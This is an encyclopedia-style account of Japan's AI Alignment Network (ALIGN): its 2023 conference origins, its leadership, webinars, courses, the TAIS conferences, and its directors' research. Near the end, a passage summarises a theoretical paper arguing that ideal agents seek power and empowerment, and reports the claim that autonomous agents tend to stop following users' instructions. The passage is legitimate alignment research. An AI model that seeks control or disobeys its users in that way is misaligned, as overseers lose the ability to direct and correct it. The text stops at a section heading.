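# Japan's AI Alignment Network (ALIGN): founding, activities and early results

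## The 2023 Tokyo conference and the founding of ALIGN

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is a small Japanese nonprofit that supports research on AI alignment, builds a community around it and explains the subject to the public. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, works on AI for science at Keio University and the national research institute RIKEN. Its co-founder Ryota Kanai runs Araya, a Tokyo company in AI and neuroscience. In March 2023, Araya co-hosted the first Japan AI Alignment Conference (JAC2023).

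AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, pursue what people intend or value. People in the field disagree about whose intentions should count. In a June 2024 talk, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) presented two definitions. Under the first, from a British government report, an AI system's goals and behaviour must match the values and intentions of its developer. Under the second, from the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, autonomous systems must robustly act "in our collective interests". A system that enriched its developer at everyone else's expense, as its developer intended, would meet only the first definition. Field-building is the work of bringing people, money and institutions into a research area, for example through conferences and introductory courses, as distinct from doing research such as experiments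 on language models.

### Japan before 2023

Japan began debating how to govern AI early. Takahashi's account begins around 2015, with academic initiatives such as the "AI and Society" meetings. In 2017 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, with Takahashi among the experts involved, published draft guidelines on AI research and development for international discussion. The "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" followed in 2019. After generative AI arrived, the government launched the Hiroshima AI Process with the other G7 countries in 2023, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. In February 2024 it set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) places directly after the Hiroshima discussions.

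Most of this activity concerned harms that were already apparent, such as bias, privacy, copyright and fake news. Takahashi saw little Japanese attention to the long-term risks of more capable AI, and thought Japanese researchers had only a minor presence in alignment. The foreign organisers of JAC2023 took a similar view. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* says that people in Japan discussed AI safety but had paid very little attention to alignment ideas, although the researchers the organisers had met on earlier trips were receptive and wanted to learn more. Both accounts come from people who were setting out to fill the gap they describe, but they fit the history of grassroots activity given by Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of the study group AI Safety Tokyo. Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* says that gatherings on AI safety began in 2018 but became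 regular only after AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023. The group's main activity is a weekly seminar on the research literature, according to AI Safety 東京's *自己紹介* (a self-introduction).

Some Japanese researchers had thought for years about very capable machines. Takahashi had written a paper in 2018 on scenarios for future machine intelligence, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, later an ALIGN director, was already chairing the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes brain-inspired general AI. But few of these researchers took part in the discussion that American and British groups called alignment. *Event details* (2023), the JAC2023 page by its hosts, Conjecture and Araya, described research in Japan and the West as having "progressed mostly independently", which is probably the fairest description.

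People disagreed about whether that mattered. Takahashi called it a missed opportunity, because Japan is the only Asian member of the G7, has a large population of researchers and could bring cultural variety to global governance. Shoka Kadoi's question on the online forum LessWrong, *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan* (Kadoi, 2023), drew replies on both sides. One reader pointed out that the rapid progress was coming from the United States and asked why anyone should spend scarce effort on Japan. Another answered that Japanese academics might be less "allergic" to alignment than Western ones, in which case the ideas could return to America with more credibility.

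In *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons of AI alignment"), ALIGN director Yusuke Hayashi (2025) conceded to an audience that Japan was not even on the track in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. But Hayashi argued that outsiders can still contribute to alignment, citing OpenAI's release of its o3 model. OpenAI invited outside researchers to test the model's safety and drew on risk research by bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute. The example supports a narrower claim than Hayashi needs, since those evaluators had a developer willing to give them access. It does show that a country without a leading laboratory can still take part in the research.

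### The conference of March 2023

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Araya held JAC2023 on 11 and 12 March 2023 at a conference centre in Kudanshita, in central Tokyo. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks from advanced AI, paid for the event and for some participants' travel. Conjecture had announced an exchange in which Japanese researchers would learn about the problem of controlling advanced AI and current work on it, and Western researchers would hear different ideas from Japan.

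The programme moved from exposition towards planning. According to the *JAC2023 Agenda* (2023), Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy opened the first day, and Kanai then talked with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety work, about attitudes in the West and in Japan. Half an hour on alignment came next, then half an hour on Japanese safety research, then discussion in groups of five. In the afternoon Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, took questions. Participants then chose among four themes:

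- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model
- the concepts and philosophy of alignment
- AI applications, and whether alignment techniques are keeping up with them
- policy, governance and field-building

Sunday morning was for participants' short talks in one room and conversation in the other. Kanai was scheduled to speak on consciousness and intelligence, and Yamakawa on "Life revolution and Digital sapience". The afternoon was for "getting concrete", with time for research proposals, careers and funding, and finally a discussion among everyone about what to do next.

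The organisers had wanted a small event of 30 to 40 people, but 65 attended and some others had to be turned away. Of the 65, 48 came in person (21 from the West and 27 from Japan) and 17 attended online. The in-person total was close to the figure of about 50 that Conjecture gave shortly before the event.

In a survey after the conference, 91% of respondents said they would recommend it to a friend. They valued the networking most. Nearly all the Japanese respondents thought they had learned something about alignment, and a majority of all respondents left with a sense of urgency. Conjecture did not publish how many people answered, so it is unclear whether the 91% reflects the views of most participants or only a minority who liked the event. Western participants tended to rate the conference as less helpful, and one found it no help at all. Conjecture's staff concluded that people who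 already knew the field had probably not advanced their research ideas. Much of the weekend had gone to explaining basics to newcomers, and there were no separate groups for technically advanced participants.

The event took little staff time to organise. Over three months, one Conjecture operations employee spent half their time on it and another spent a tenth, a little under two months of work for one person. Researchers also contributed some hours, and there was a weekly one-hour meeting with Araya. The participants gave more time in total. The organisers counted two days for each of them, plus an intercontinental journey for some of the Western researchers.

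### What the organisers would have done differently

Conjecture had invited the Western participants and Araya the Japanese ones, but the two had not spent enough time discussing who would be valuable to have there. They had also not tried to judge anyone's ability in advance, "with the natural consequence that some participants didn't appear very skilled", as Conjecture put it. The staff regarded the guest list as one of the largest influences on whether such an event achieves anything.

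The conference fell on the same weekend as what one organiser understood to be an institute-wide event at RIKEN, a leading Japanese research institute and an obvious source of participants. Araya had searched public listings for clashes but learned of this one only weeks after the invitations had gone out. Some RIKEN researchers came anyway, and others said they would have come on another date. The organiser recommended asking a few key people about the date before fixing it.

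The opening talk on alignment was too fast and too technical, and participants told the organisers they would have liked more of the field's history. Everyone spoke English, but with varying fluency, and "alignment" translates poorly into Japanese, which made the talk harder to follow. Some Japanese participants also began with different assumptions about whether a superintelligence would be a threat. Feedback on the moderation was mixed: some people were confused about what they should be discussing, while others wanted the organisers to stop steering them.

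The planning sessions on the second afternoon disappointed the organisers most. Bringing everyone together to agree on next steps produced little of value, and some participants left no closer to a research agenda and not knowing where to look for funding. Conjecture's staff concluded that small groups with good facilitators would have worked better.

In a reply to *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, a Tokyo lawyer who was a founding member of AI Safety Tokyo argued that the main problem was abstraction, and that translation mattered less and less. The lawyer thought that listeners who reason from context struggle to follow the usual argument, which goes from a low probability of a very specific catastrophe to a demand for urgent preventive action. They would more readily accept an argument that social disruption is likely and that people should gather information about it. Another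 reader complained of having met nobody "over the weekend" who had ever run a safety-critical system in a field such as aviation or nuclear energy, and thought grounded arguments ought to do well in a country with a reputation for avoiding risk. The lawyer admitted that the claim about framing needed much more support. A simple test would be to have the same speaker give both versions of the talk.

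### World A and World B

Before the conference, Conjecture's staff hoped that in the best case it would start a conversation about alignment in Japan that continued without them. In the median case, they expected to meet two or three sharp researchers eager to work on the problem directly. By the time they wrote their review, they seemed to have roughly achieved the median case. Conjecture was talking to two researchers about projects, and Araya had hired at least one person to work on alignment full time. There were also signs of the best case. Conference participants, including the community organisers Anneke Pogarell and Moon Nagai, had created a Slack channel called AI Alignment Japan, with nearly 150 members. Some people had begun translating texts, and others were planning to apply for grants.

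Conjecture nevertheless declined to say whether the event had worked in the way that mattered, because the evidence fitted two scenarios. In "World A", a few bright students and companies are now chatting about alignment, but the group may stop growing and may never contribute an idea to the field. In "World B", the same first conversations grow and lead to valuable research or debate. Either world would include a Slack channel with 150 members and one new job at a company whose chief executive had co-organised the conference. Only later work could show which scenario was true, and the organisers were writing too soon to see it.

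The distinction was useful for deciding whether to repeat the exercise. In World A, Conjecture probably should not host more such events, though the failure might have come from something the next host could avoid, such as the choice of weekend. In World B, more events would be worthwhile, perhaps with somebody else in charge.

The two worlds leave out the possibility that Japanese interest in alignment could have grown after March 2023 for reasons unconnected with the conference. Generative AI was new and widespread, the Hiroshima process began two months later, and one reader of Kadoi's question had already noticed mainstream newspapers starting to write about AI risk. A healthy Japanese field some years later would be evidence for World B, but only weak evidence that JAC2023 caused it.

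### When ALIGN began

The same caution applies to ALIGN. Kanai co-organised the conference and co-founded ALIGN, and Yamakawa was on the conference programme and became an ALIGN director. But Takahashi, explaining why the founders acted, pointed to Japan's neglect of long-term risk and did not mention the conference. The *JAC2023 Agenda* gave a memo or letter and a scientific steering committee as examples of what participants might do next, but not a new nonprofit. The conference may well have helped to bring the founders together, though nobody involved says so outright in these accounts.

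Takahashi gave two founding dates for ALIGN in material for the same talk, delivered on 30 June 2024 at a public forum on AI governance in Yokohama. The abstract, in OIST's *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), gives the date as "in 2023". On the slides, Takahashi wrote "established Sep. 2024", which is more than two months after the talk.

The abstract is almost certainly right about the year. By the day of the talk, ALIGN had a chair, directors and about 100 active members on its Slack workspace, and it had already held webinars and study groups. Takahashi's slides also cite an ALIGN blog entry from May 2024. The most likely explanation is a wrong digit in the slides, which would put the founding in September 2023. The slides contain a similar error, dating the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that began in 2014, to 2024.

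However, Takahashi's slides announce a "flagship event" for 9 September 2024, with guests from universities, industry and government. Kadoi returned to the question of 11 March 2023 "nearly a year and a half" later and described a symposium held the previous day to celebrate ALIGN's establishment. These were very probably the same event, since 9 September 2024 is two days short of a year and a half after 11 March 2023.

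A celebration of that sort could have been held a year late, or it could have marked a legal step such as incorporation. ALIGN's full Japanese name, 一般社団法人AIアライメントネットワーク, begins with the term for a general incorporated association, a common form for Japanese nonprofits that exists in law only from the day of its registration. A group that started work in 2023 could therefore have registered in 2024, and "Sep. 2024" could have been a planned date rather than an error. But Takahashi used the past tense on the slide, and the abstract already calls ALIGN a non-profit organisation established in 2023. The founding can safely be dated to 2023, probably September, but the date of incorporation is uncertain.

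### People and aims

Takahashi introduced the leadership in June 2024 as follows.

| Person | Post at ALIGN | Work elsewhere at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Koichi Takahashi | Chair | Project professor at Keio University; principal investigator at RIKEN |
| Ryota Kanai | Co-founder | Chief executive of Araya |
| Ippei Fujisawa | Director | Researcher at Araya |
| Hiroshi Yamakawa | Director | Chair of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative; principal researcher at the University of Tokyo |
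| Yusuke Hayashi | Director | Senior researcher at Digital Design |
| Ryuichi Maruyama | Chief operating officer (tentative) | Not stated |

Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety in the United States, was an external adviser. The choice fits the model Takahashi had in mind, since the talk noted that many of the growing number of safety organisations in America, Britain and Canada were independent nonprofits. When Hayashi presented the organisation again a year later, the same five people were in place and Maruyama's post was still tentative. Hayashi had by then moved to a company called Humanity Brain. *Hayashi Yusuke*, a profile by the Tokyo arts centre CCBT, traces Hayashi's route to AI alignment from quantum entanglement around black holes through a job at the Bank of Japan.

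ALIGN conducts and supports research, connects researchers and practitioners with each other, communicates with the public and makes proposals for society. Takahashi also wanted a broader definition of alignment than the usual one. In the talk, Takahashi described the narrow sense as making today's AI follow the shared intentions of its developers and users while preventing harm and misuse. The broader definition also covers the control of more capable and autonomous AI in the future, and whole societies in which people and AI systems interact. It therefore counts both work on the inner structure of language models and work in the social sciences as alignment research. This gives a small organisation in a country with few specialists many more people to recruit, but the term may become too broad to define a field.

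Takahashi's one objective for the following year and a half, to about the end of 2025, was to make alignment and safety "a normal part of public discussion, research, and policy consideration in Japan". ALIGN was to become a hub between government bodies, national and university laboratories, industry associations, and foreign institutions. Takahashi set no numerical targets, whether for papers, researchers or mentions in policy documents, so it would be hard to judge whether ALIGN had met the objective. The September symposium helped early on. According to Kadoi, representatives of ALIGN, J-AISI and the AI Governance Association, an industry body, all told the audience that they wanted to work together.

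## Webinars, courses, conferences and translation

In June 2024 Ryuichi Maruyama, ALIGN's tentative chief operating officer, hosted a webinar with Ryan Kidd of MATS, an American programme that trains AI safety researchers. Maruyama said there that few people in Japan were highly interested in alignment, which was why an organisation like ALIGN had a role to play. ALIGN tried to reach more people through online talks, study groups, a course, a contest and public events, often with partners. It does not seem to have published an activity report, so this account relies on the "Progress" slide in Takahashi's June 2024 talk, event listings, one transcript and later write-ups by attendees and partner groups.

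### The webinars

The webinars let people in Japan hear and question researchers from abroad. AI Alignment Network's *ALIGN Webinar #13 with Allison Duettmann* and *ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy* give the same one-hour timetable: five minutes of opening remarks, 45 minutes from the guest and ten minutes of questions. Both guests were to speak and present slides in English, but listeners could ask questions in Japanese. ALIGN co-hosted its second webinar with a group called AI Alignment Talk from Japan, according to AI Alignment Network's *#2 Tan Zhi Xuan on the pluralism in AI Alignment*.

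| Webinar | Date | Guest and subject | Number listed as "Went" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Probably by mid-May 2024 | Tan Zhi Xuan, doctoral student at MIT, on pluralism in alignment | 22 |
| Number not stated | 13 June 2024 | Ryan Kidd of MATS, on building the field of AI safety | Not stated |
| 13 | 25 January 2025 | Allison Duettmann, head of the Foresight Institute, on differential technology development | 35 |
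| 14 | Not stated | Vanessa Kosoy, alignment theorist, on infra-Bayesian physicalism | 61 |

Tan's webinar, which had 22 people on its list, was about how AI could serve people's collective interests when their values differ. ALIGN's chair, Takahashi, presented two definitions of alignment at a public forum in Yokohama on 30 June 2024, and one was Tan's. It came with a link to an ALIGN blog entry whose address contains the date 18 May 2024 and the name of the webinar's co-host, Mari Izumikawa. The webinar had therefore probably taken place by then and supplied the definition.

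Kidd had spoken at a conference in Tokyo that April and met people from ALIGN there. *Talks & Presentations* dates the webinar to 13 June. Kidd argued that AI safety was short of trained people. Under one model, which Kidd found useful but did not fully agree with, a problem as hard as the Apollo programme would need about 90,000 scientists and engineers. A field growing by 28% a year would fall far short of that by the 2030s, when AI was expected to transform the economy, according to forecasts Kidd cited. Kidd later regretted not having time for rebuttals.

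The questions suggest an audience that already followed the subject. One listener, named in the transcript as "Bioshock", asked how seriously people in AI safety took a recent forecast of AGI by 2027. Yamakawa asked how to explain an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, to people who find the idea unintuitive. Kidd suggested calling it a feedback loop. Bioshock seems to have stayed involved. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, Yamakawa (2026) announced a new group within ALIGN whose council included someone who posts about AI risk on X as "bioshok", very probably the same person. ALIGN did not necessarily recruit them through the webinar, since they may have been a member before it.

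The two later guests spoke on more specialised subjects. Duettmann's was differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that make people safer relative to those that create danger. Duettmann was to apply it to alignment, biosecurity and nanotechnology. Kosoy's framework belongs to the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners. Such theories usually describe the world from the agent's own standpoint, but Kosoy frames hypotheses about the world in terms of computation. ALIGN advertised this as groundwork for a theory of how AI could learn human values without perverse incentives. Kosoy's talk has the largest of the three counts, although its topic is far from introductory.

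The counts come from Luma, an event registration site, and probably do not measure attendance. TAIS (2025), the Luma listing for a Tokyo conference on AI safety, shows the same label beside 169 people, although the organisers had limited seating to 120. Some people may have come and gone during the day, but Luma more likely counts registrations. If so, 61 people registered to hear Kosoy, and probably fewer logged on.

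The figures show that ALIGN's webinars interested dozens of people rather than hundreds. They cannot show how many of those people lived in Japan, were new to alignment, or came every time, and they exclude anyone who watched a recording later. Three counts from at least fourteen webinars are also too few to show growth, and a well-known speaker can bring followers from anywhere. The numbering of the series is better evidence of effort. If the second webinar took place by mid-May 2024, ALIGN held eleven more in a little over eight months, or about one every three weeks.

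### Study groups, a course and a contest

The study groups met in Japanese and involved some reading. By June 2024 they had covered interpretability, AI governance, and "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that seeks mathematical guarantees about how a system will behave. ALIGN has given no figures for how often the groups met or how many people attended.

The introductory course was the activity best suited to the shortage Maruyama described. A webinar on infra-Bayesian physicalism is of little use to a newcomer to alignment, and a study group on interpretability is not much easier. Maruyama told Kidd that ALIGN would start a Japanese version of AI Safety Fundamentals, an existing English-language course, "next month". Two and a half weeks later, Takahashi announced a launch on 10 July 2024 and called the course the first introduction to alignment in Japanese.

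Both statements describe plans. No enrolment figures, completion figures or participant accounts seem to be public, so nobody outside ALIGN can say how many people finished the course or be sure that it opened on time. This is the most important gap in the public record of ALIGN's activities, because twenty people who had worked through a course in their own language would be better evidence of a growing field than sixty names on a webinar list.

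ALIGN also ran a "Superintelligence Future Scenario Contest" with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). Takahashi had already written about such scenarios and sat on the committee of the society's special interest group on AGI, so the theme and partner were natural choices. The slide lists the contest as progress but gives no winner or number of entries, and the contest may still have been under way. Its most likely audience was AI researchers who had never thought of themselves as working on safety.

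### Yokohama, the symposium and the academic society

The forum where Takahashi spoke on 30 June 2024 was ALIGN's widest public platform that summer. The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's web page *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024) describes a full day of talks at the Pacifico Yokohama conference centre, held alongside a large international congress on computational intelligence. Attendance was free, in person or online, and the organisers hoped to attract students and ordinary citizens as well as experts. ALIGN was one of nine sponsors, and Takahashi and Kanai were two of the eight co-organisers.

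Takahashi was scheduled to speak between Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI. Bengio and Russell were to speak by video, as were three of the other nine speakers. One of those three, Jaan Tallinn, was scheduled to talk with Kanai again, as he had at JAC2023. The Japanese government sent Yoichi Iida from the communications ministry and Akiko Murakami, the head of J-AISI.

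The speakers disagreed about regulation in their abstracts. Bengio wanted national rules and international treaties for projects to build AGI, and Russell thought regulation might be needed to correct the direction of the whole field. Murakami argued that AI was changing too fast for "hard regulation" and that guidelines and information were therefore more useful. Including this disagreement in one programme had some value for an organisation that wanted long-term risk to enter Japanese policy discussion. OIST later posted Yi Zeng's talk and slides, so at least part of the programme went ahead, but it gives no attendance figure.

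In Yokohama, Takahashi announced four further events, including the course. ALIGN also planned to take part in Funding the Commons Tokyo, a gathering for people who fund and build public goods, on 24 July, and to host a session at a robot ethics conference at Keio University between 29 and 31 July. OIST listed the conference as a related event, but there is no independent evidence that ALIGN took part in either. The fourth event was the September symposium. It is the only one of the four with outside confirmation, which comes from Kadoi. Its known result is that the speakers said they wanted to collaborate, a statement that required little of them.

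ALIGN's link with JSAI continued after the contest. At the society's 2025 conference, ALIGN director Yusuke Hayashi organised a session on 27 May with researchers from the University of Tokyo and the internet companies LINE Yahoo and CyberAgent. Sakamoto, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), all from CyberAgent, presented the first of the session's five papers. Two days later, Ryota Takatsuki of ALIGN and the University of Tokyo co-organised another session of five papers, beginning with Aoki, Takatsuki and Minegishi (2025).

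Two of the papers in Takatsuki's session had authors who listed ALIGN as an affiliation, but none in Hayashi's did. Hayashi's session was therefore field-building in the strict sense, with an ALIGN director giving other people a place to present their research. The speakers might well have presented the same work elsewhere, but the session made ALIGN part of the normal programme of Japanese AI research, which ALIGN could not have achieved by holding only its own events.

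### TAIS 2024 and 2025

The largest AI safety event that ALIGN collaborated on in these years was the first Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS), held on 5 and 6 April 2024 at a conference hall in Odaiba, on Tokyo Bay. AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research, an AI company, organised it, and ALIGN was one of three collaborators, with Reaktor Japan and the AI Industry Foundation. The organisers' retrospective, *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* (2024), does not describe ALIGN's contribution, so credit for the results belongs mainly to the two organisers.

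The organisers wanted to show Japanese newcomers what technical safety research looks like. They also wanted to give experienced researchers a reason to come, in response to feedback from JAC2023. The programme had 18 talks across six research areas, with speakers from Anthropic, DeepMind, Araya and several safety organisations. Researchers sent in 25 submissions, and the organisers judged 19 relevant. They offered five of those a talk and the other 14 a place in a poster session. Seven posters were shown, two without their authors present.

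Over the two days, 105 people attended in person, including speakers. About 400 people opened the live stream, but no more than 18 watched at once, so the total is a poor measure of how many followed the talks.

After the conference, 68 of the 105 in-person attendees answered a survey. The organisers report this as a 58% response rate, but it is 65%. A rate of 58% would fit a survey sent to about 117 people, perhaps everyone who had registered.

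Their fear about experienced participants was mostly unfounded. Fifteen of the 19 speakers replied, and 13 said the conference had been worth the effort and the other things they could have done with the time. If the four who didn't reply all disagreed, the share would be 68%, slightly below the "at least 70%" in the retrospective. The 26 respondents who were new to AI safety had no more trouble with the talks than the specialists did. They were the group most likely to be highly satisfied, but also the only group in which anyone was neutral.

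The organisers had hoped for more new research partnerships. About 31 respondents (45%) said they had met a new collaborator. If nobody who skipped the survey had met one, the share of all attendees would be 29%. Researchers with a strong publication record were much less likely to report a new collaboration, perhaps because they already had enough. The organisers acknowledged that respondents expected to work with their new collaborators but had not yet done so. They did not publish a later count of joint papers or projects to compare with the 45%.

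When asked what they wanted more of, 60% of respondents chose structured networking, 40% unstructured networking and 30% lectures. TAIS 2025, held on 12 April at Tokyo Midtown Tower, partly met these preferences. It replaced the two days of lectures with a single afternoon built around two 105-minute workshops, and added a 45-minute lunch break for networking and an evening social for 80 people. The event was much shorter, although some 2024 respondents had asked for an extra day.

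Kanai, listed under both Araya and ALIGN, led the first workshop, on "global workspace" theory. According to this theory, a mind becomes conscious of information when that information is broadcast to many specialised processes at once. Kanai was to connect the theory with conscious AI and with interfaces between brains. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI led the second workshop, on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and how to secure it. No survey like the 2024 one has been published, so it is impossible to tell whether the workshops led to more collaboration than the lectures had. The conference moved to Oxford in 2026.

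### Japanese and English

Most attendees at TAIS 2024 lived in Japan, but most were not Japanese nationals, and only 20% were native Japanese speakers. The organisers had tried to attract more Japanese attendees by translating the website, press releases and official messages into Japanese and by writing directly to Japanese universities and media. They had also considered simultaneous interpretation of the talks, but the cost was "prohibitively high".

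In the survey, attendees with weaker English found the talks harder to follow but were about as satisfied as everyone else, possibly because about 45% of attendees spoke at least conversational Japanese and newcomers could enjoy the breaks. But the survey went only to attendees, 80% of whom could handle technical English, so it probably missed Japanese researchers who were put off by two days of lectures in English. The organisers recognised this. They also suggested another explanation for the makeup of the audience, that AI safety is so much more popular in the West that even Japan's small migrant population contains more interested people than the rest of the country.

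The two explanations call for different remedies. If language is the obstacle, interpreters or events in Japanese would bring people in, but if interest is lacking, they would mostly add expense. ALIGN's own community somewhat supports the first explanation. Kadoi described researchers from various fields using its Slack workspace to discuss alignment, including the risk of human extinction, mainly in Japanese. Hayashi put the community at more than 290 members in June 2025. Takahashi had counted about 100 a year earlier, but those were "active" members, so the community may not have tripled. Joining a Slack workspace also takes far less commitment than attending a conference. Even so, a few hundred members is evidence against the idea that hardly anybody in Japan is interested.

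ALIGN and AI Safety Tokyo divided the work by language. AI Safety Tokyo explains in Japanese on its study group page that its meetings are in English and that ALIGN holds study meetings in Japanese. The English group, which met monthly by 2025, aims its discussions at technically minded people with no background in the field. The two groups had some contact, since Hayashi presented a paper co-written with Takahashi at one of the English meetings. But a newcomer's first language would decide which group they met first, and foreign researchers visiting Tokyo were more likely to meet the English-speaking one.

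The word "alignment" translates poorly, which causes difficulty with both groups. Conjecture reported worries from the discussions at JAC2023 that Japanese listeners would find it harder to grasp what a "misaligned" AI system is, and that a community might grow more slowly under such a name. ALIGN kept the word anyway. Its Japanese name uses アライメント, a phonetic spelling of the English term, which foreign partners can easily recognise but which explains nothing to Japanese readers who don't know the term. The Yokohama organisers used plainer wording. In English they asked how to "harness" evolving AI, and the Japanese title given by OIST uses the everyday verb 手なずける, which means "to tame".

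People outside ALIGN did most of the known translation from this period. Participants in JAC2023 began translating alignment texts into Japanese in 2023, and the Japanese publicity for TAIS came from its own organisers. In Yokohama, the plan was for software to translate the English talks into Japanese, with support from the translation company PokeTalk. ALIGN wrote its webinar announcements in both languages, and any Japanese course would have needed Japanese material, but there is no public list of papers or textbooks that ALIGN translated. When Yamakawa asked how to explain rapid AI progress to the public, Kidd suggested Japanese versions of two English reports. It is unknown whether anyone at ALIGN acted on the suggestion.

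Members also relied on machine translation. Kadoi, who does not speak fluent English, wrote about the symposium in Japanese and translated the text with DeepL. Machine translation works well for written comments but less well for ten minutes of live questions at the end of a webinar. Kadoi then asked foreign readers to run an ALIGN article through a translator into their own language, as Japanese readers usually do with foreign texts.

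## ALIGN's research and the idea of living alongside advanced AI

ALIGN's directors also did their own research. In the June 2024 talk in Yokohama, Takahashi placed this research on a map of the field with two axes, one running from present to future AI and the other from single models to whole societies.

| | Existing AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single models | Make today's AI follow the shared intent of developers and users, and prevent harm and misuse | Control more capable and autonomous AI, and align its behaviour with human values |
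| Whole societies | A harmonious society of humans and AI | A harmonious society of humans, AI and AGI |

Most familiar alignment techniques, such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, belong in the top row. Takahashi's reasons for widening the field were that AI is evolving and that it "does not function in isolation". The aim in the bottom row is harmony rather than control. One ALIGN project turned this aim into the more precise question of whether a population of humans, AI systems and superintelligences (AI far more intelligent than people) has stable states, and under what conditions. A society could become unstable even if every model obeyed its owner, for instance if the owners used their models against each other. The wider aim is also much harder to test. A laboratory can check whether a model follows instructions, but nobody can experiment on a society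 that includes superintelligence.

Takahashi marked five of the directors' projects on the map. The oldest is Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), the English version of a 2018 conference paper. In the English version, Takahashi thanks Yamakawa for advice, so the two were exchanging ideas years before ALIGN existed. The others were a theory of consciousness by Kanai and Fujisawa, a study of language-model internals, Yamakawa's proposal for living with superintelligence, and the stability analysis, which Hayashi and Yamakawa were still preparing. The map probably reflects the directors' existing interests as much as any joint plan.

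### What a model learns and why it might seek control

The project on present-day models used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Many different parameter settings of a neural network can produce the same behaviour, so no parameter has a unique role. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) concludes that, for alignment, inspecting the parameters cannot establish whether a model has learned what its designer intended. The theory instead studies the geometry of all the settings that fit the data. Its "learning coefficient" describes how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the required accuracy rises, and a low value indicates an effectively simpler model. Takahashi said the aim was to find out when transformers, the networks behind language models, learn structures in data, and what those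 structures are. The method was to track the coefficient at every training step. Hayashi's paper on this was under review in June 2024, but no published version seems to exist. A year later, Hayashi reviewed the theory in a talk and cited another team's results on transformers. By November 2026, researchers had applied the approach to much larger models, as in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026).

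The directors' most complete technical result is in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025), which argues that an ideally intelligent agent would seek control over its surroundings even when control brought no immediate reward. The paper is purely theoretical.

"Universal AI" is an agent that, given enough time, performs at least as well as any other in every computable environment. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI starts with every computable environment it might be in and weights each by its prior plausibility and fit with past observations. For each available action, it calculates the best reward that could follow in each environment, takes the weighted average, and chooses the action with the highest average. Nobody can build AIXI, because this calculation covers infinitely many environments and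 every possible sequence of actions.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the exhaustive search with learning. It keeps a mixture of policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation, and puts more weight on those that better predict its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi added a term that measures how far this mixture is from the optimal policy. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

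Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. Suppose an agent stands before four doors that lead to four different rooms. Its choice can produce four distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment over the next move is two bits. An agent in a locked room has an empowerment of zero. Exact empowerment is usually too hard to compute, so researchers use an approximation called variational empowerment. The paper's central formula, in slightly simplified notation, relates the two:

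```
E = max { −𝔼[ Σ D(π* ‖ ζ) ] } + I
```

Here E is variational empowerment, and I is empowerment. D is the divergence between the optimal policy π* and the agent's mixture ζ. The formula sums D over a planned sequence of actions, averages over possible histories, and takes the best available approximation.

To derive it, Hayashi and Takahashi began with the standard definition of empowerment, which measures how well one could infer an agent's actions from their outcome. They equated the true probabilities in that inference with the optimal policy, and the approximate ones with Self-AIXI's mixture. The approximation error then became the divergence term they had added to Self-AIXI. Catt and colleagues had already proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's over unlimited time. Hayashi and Takahashi concluded that the divergence falls to zero and variational empowerment reaches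 its maximum.

They listed three idealised assumptions: the agent gives the true environment some probability from the start, has unlimited computing power and memory, and can approximate empowerment tractably.

The formula gives less support for power-seeking than the paper's discussion suggests. As D falls to zero, E rises only as far as I, the empowerment the agent already has. An agent in a locked room can follow the optimal policy and still have no empowerment. The formula therefore doesn't show that the agent would move somewhere with more options. To support that claim, Hayashi and Takahashi argued informally that earning reward often requires reaching states with many options. The convergence step also has a gap, because agents with different policies can earn the same reward.

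Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the usual explanation of power-seeking, which is that control helps an agent obtain whatever reward it is pursuing. Hayashi and Takahashi added a motive that does not depend on the reward. Given two regions with equal short-term rewards, an agent that values empowerment prefers the one where it has more possible actions and more to discover. On this account, even an AI scientist whose only goal was to find the truth might try to gain influence and keep its options open. If this informal argument is right, choosing a harmless goal for an AI would not remove the danger that it seeks power.

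In the June 2025 talk, Hayashi drew a stronger conclusion, that developers of AGI face a dilemma because reaching it requires more autonomous agents, and these tend to stop following their users' instructions. The paper's equations contain no user and no instructions, so they do not prove this dilemma, although AI Alignment Network's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025) says that the paper proved it mathematically. The dilemma is still a plausible reading of the result, and it explains why Hayashi went on to look for safety in the relations between agents.

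### Shared meaning in a mixed society

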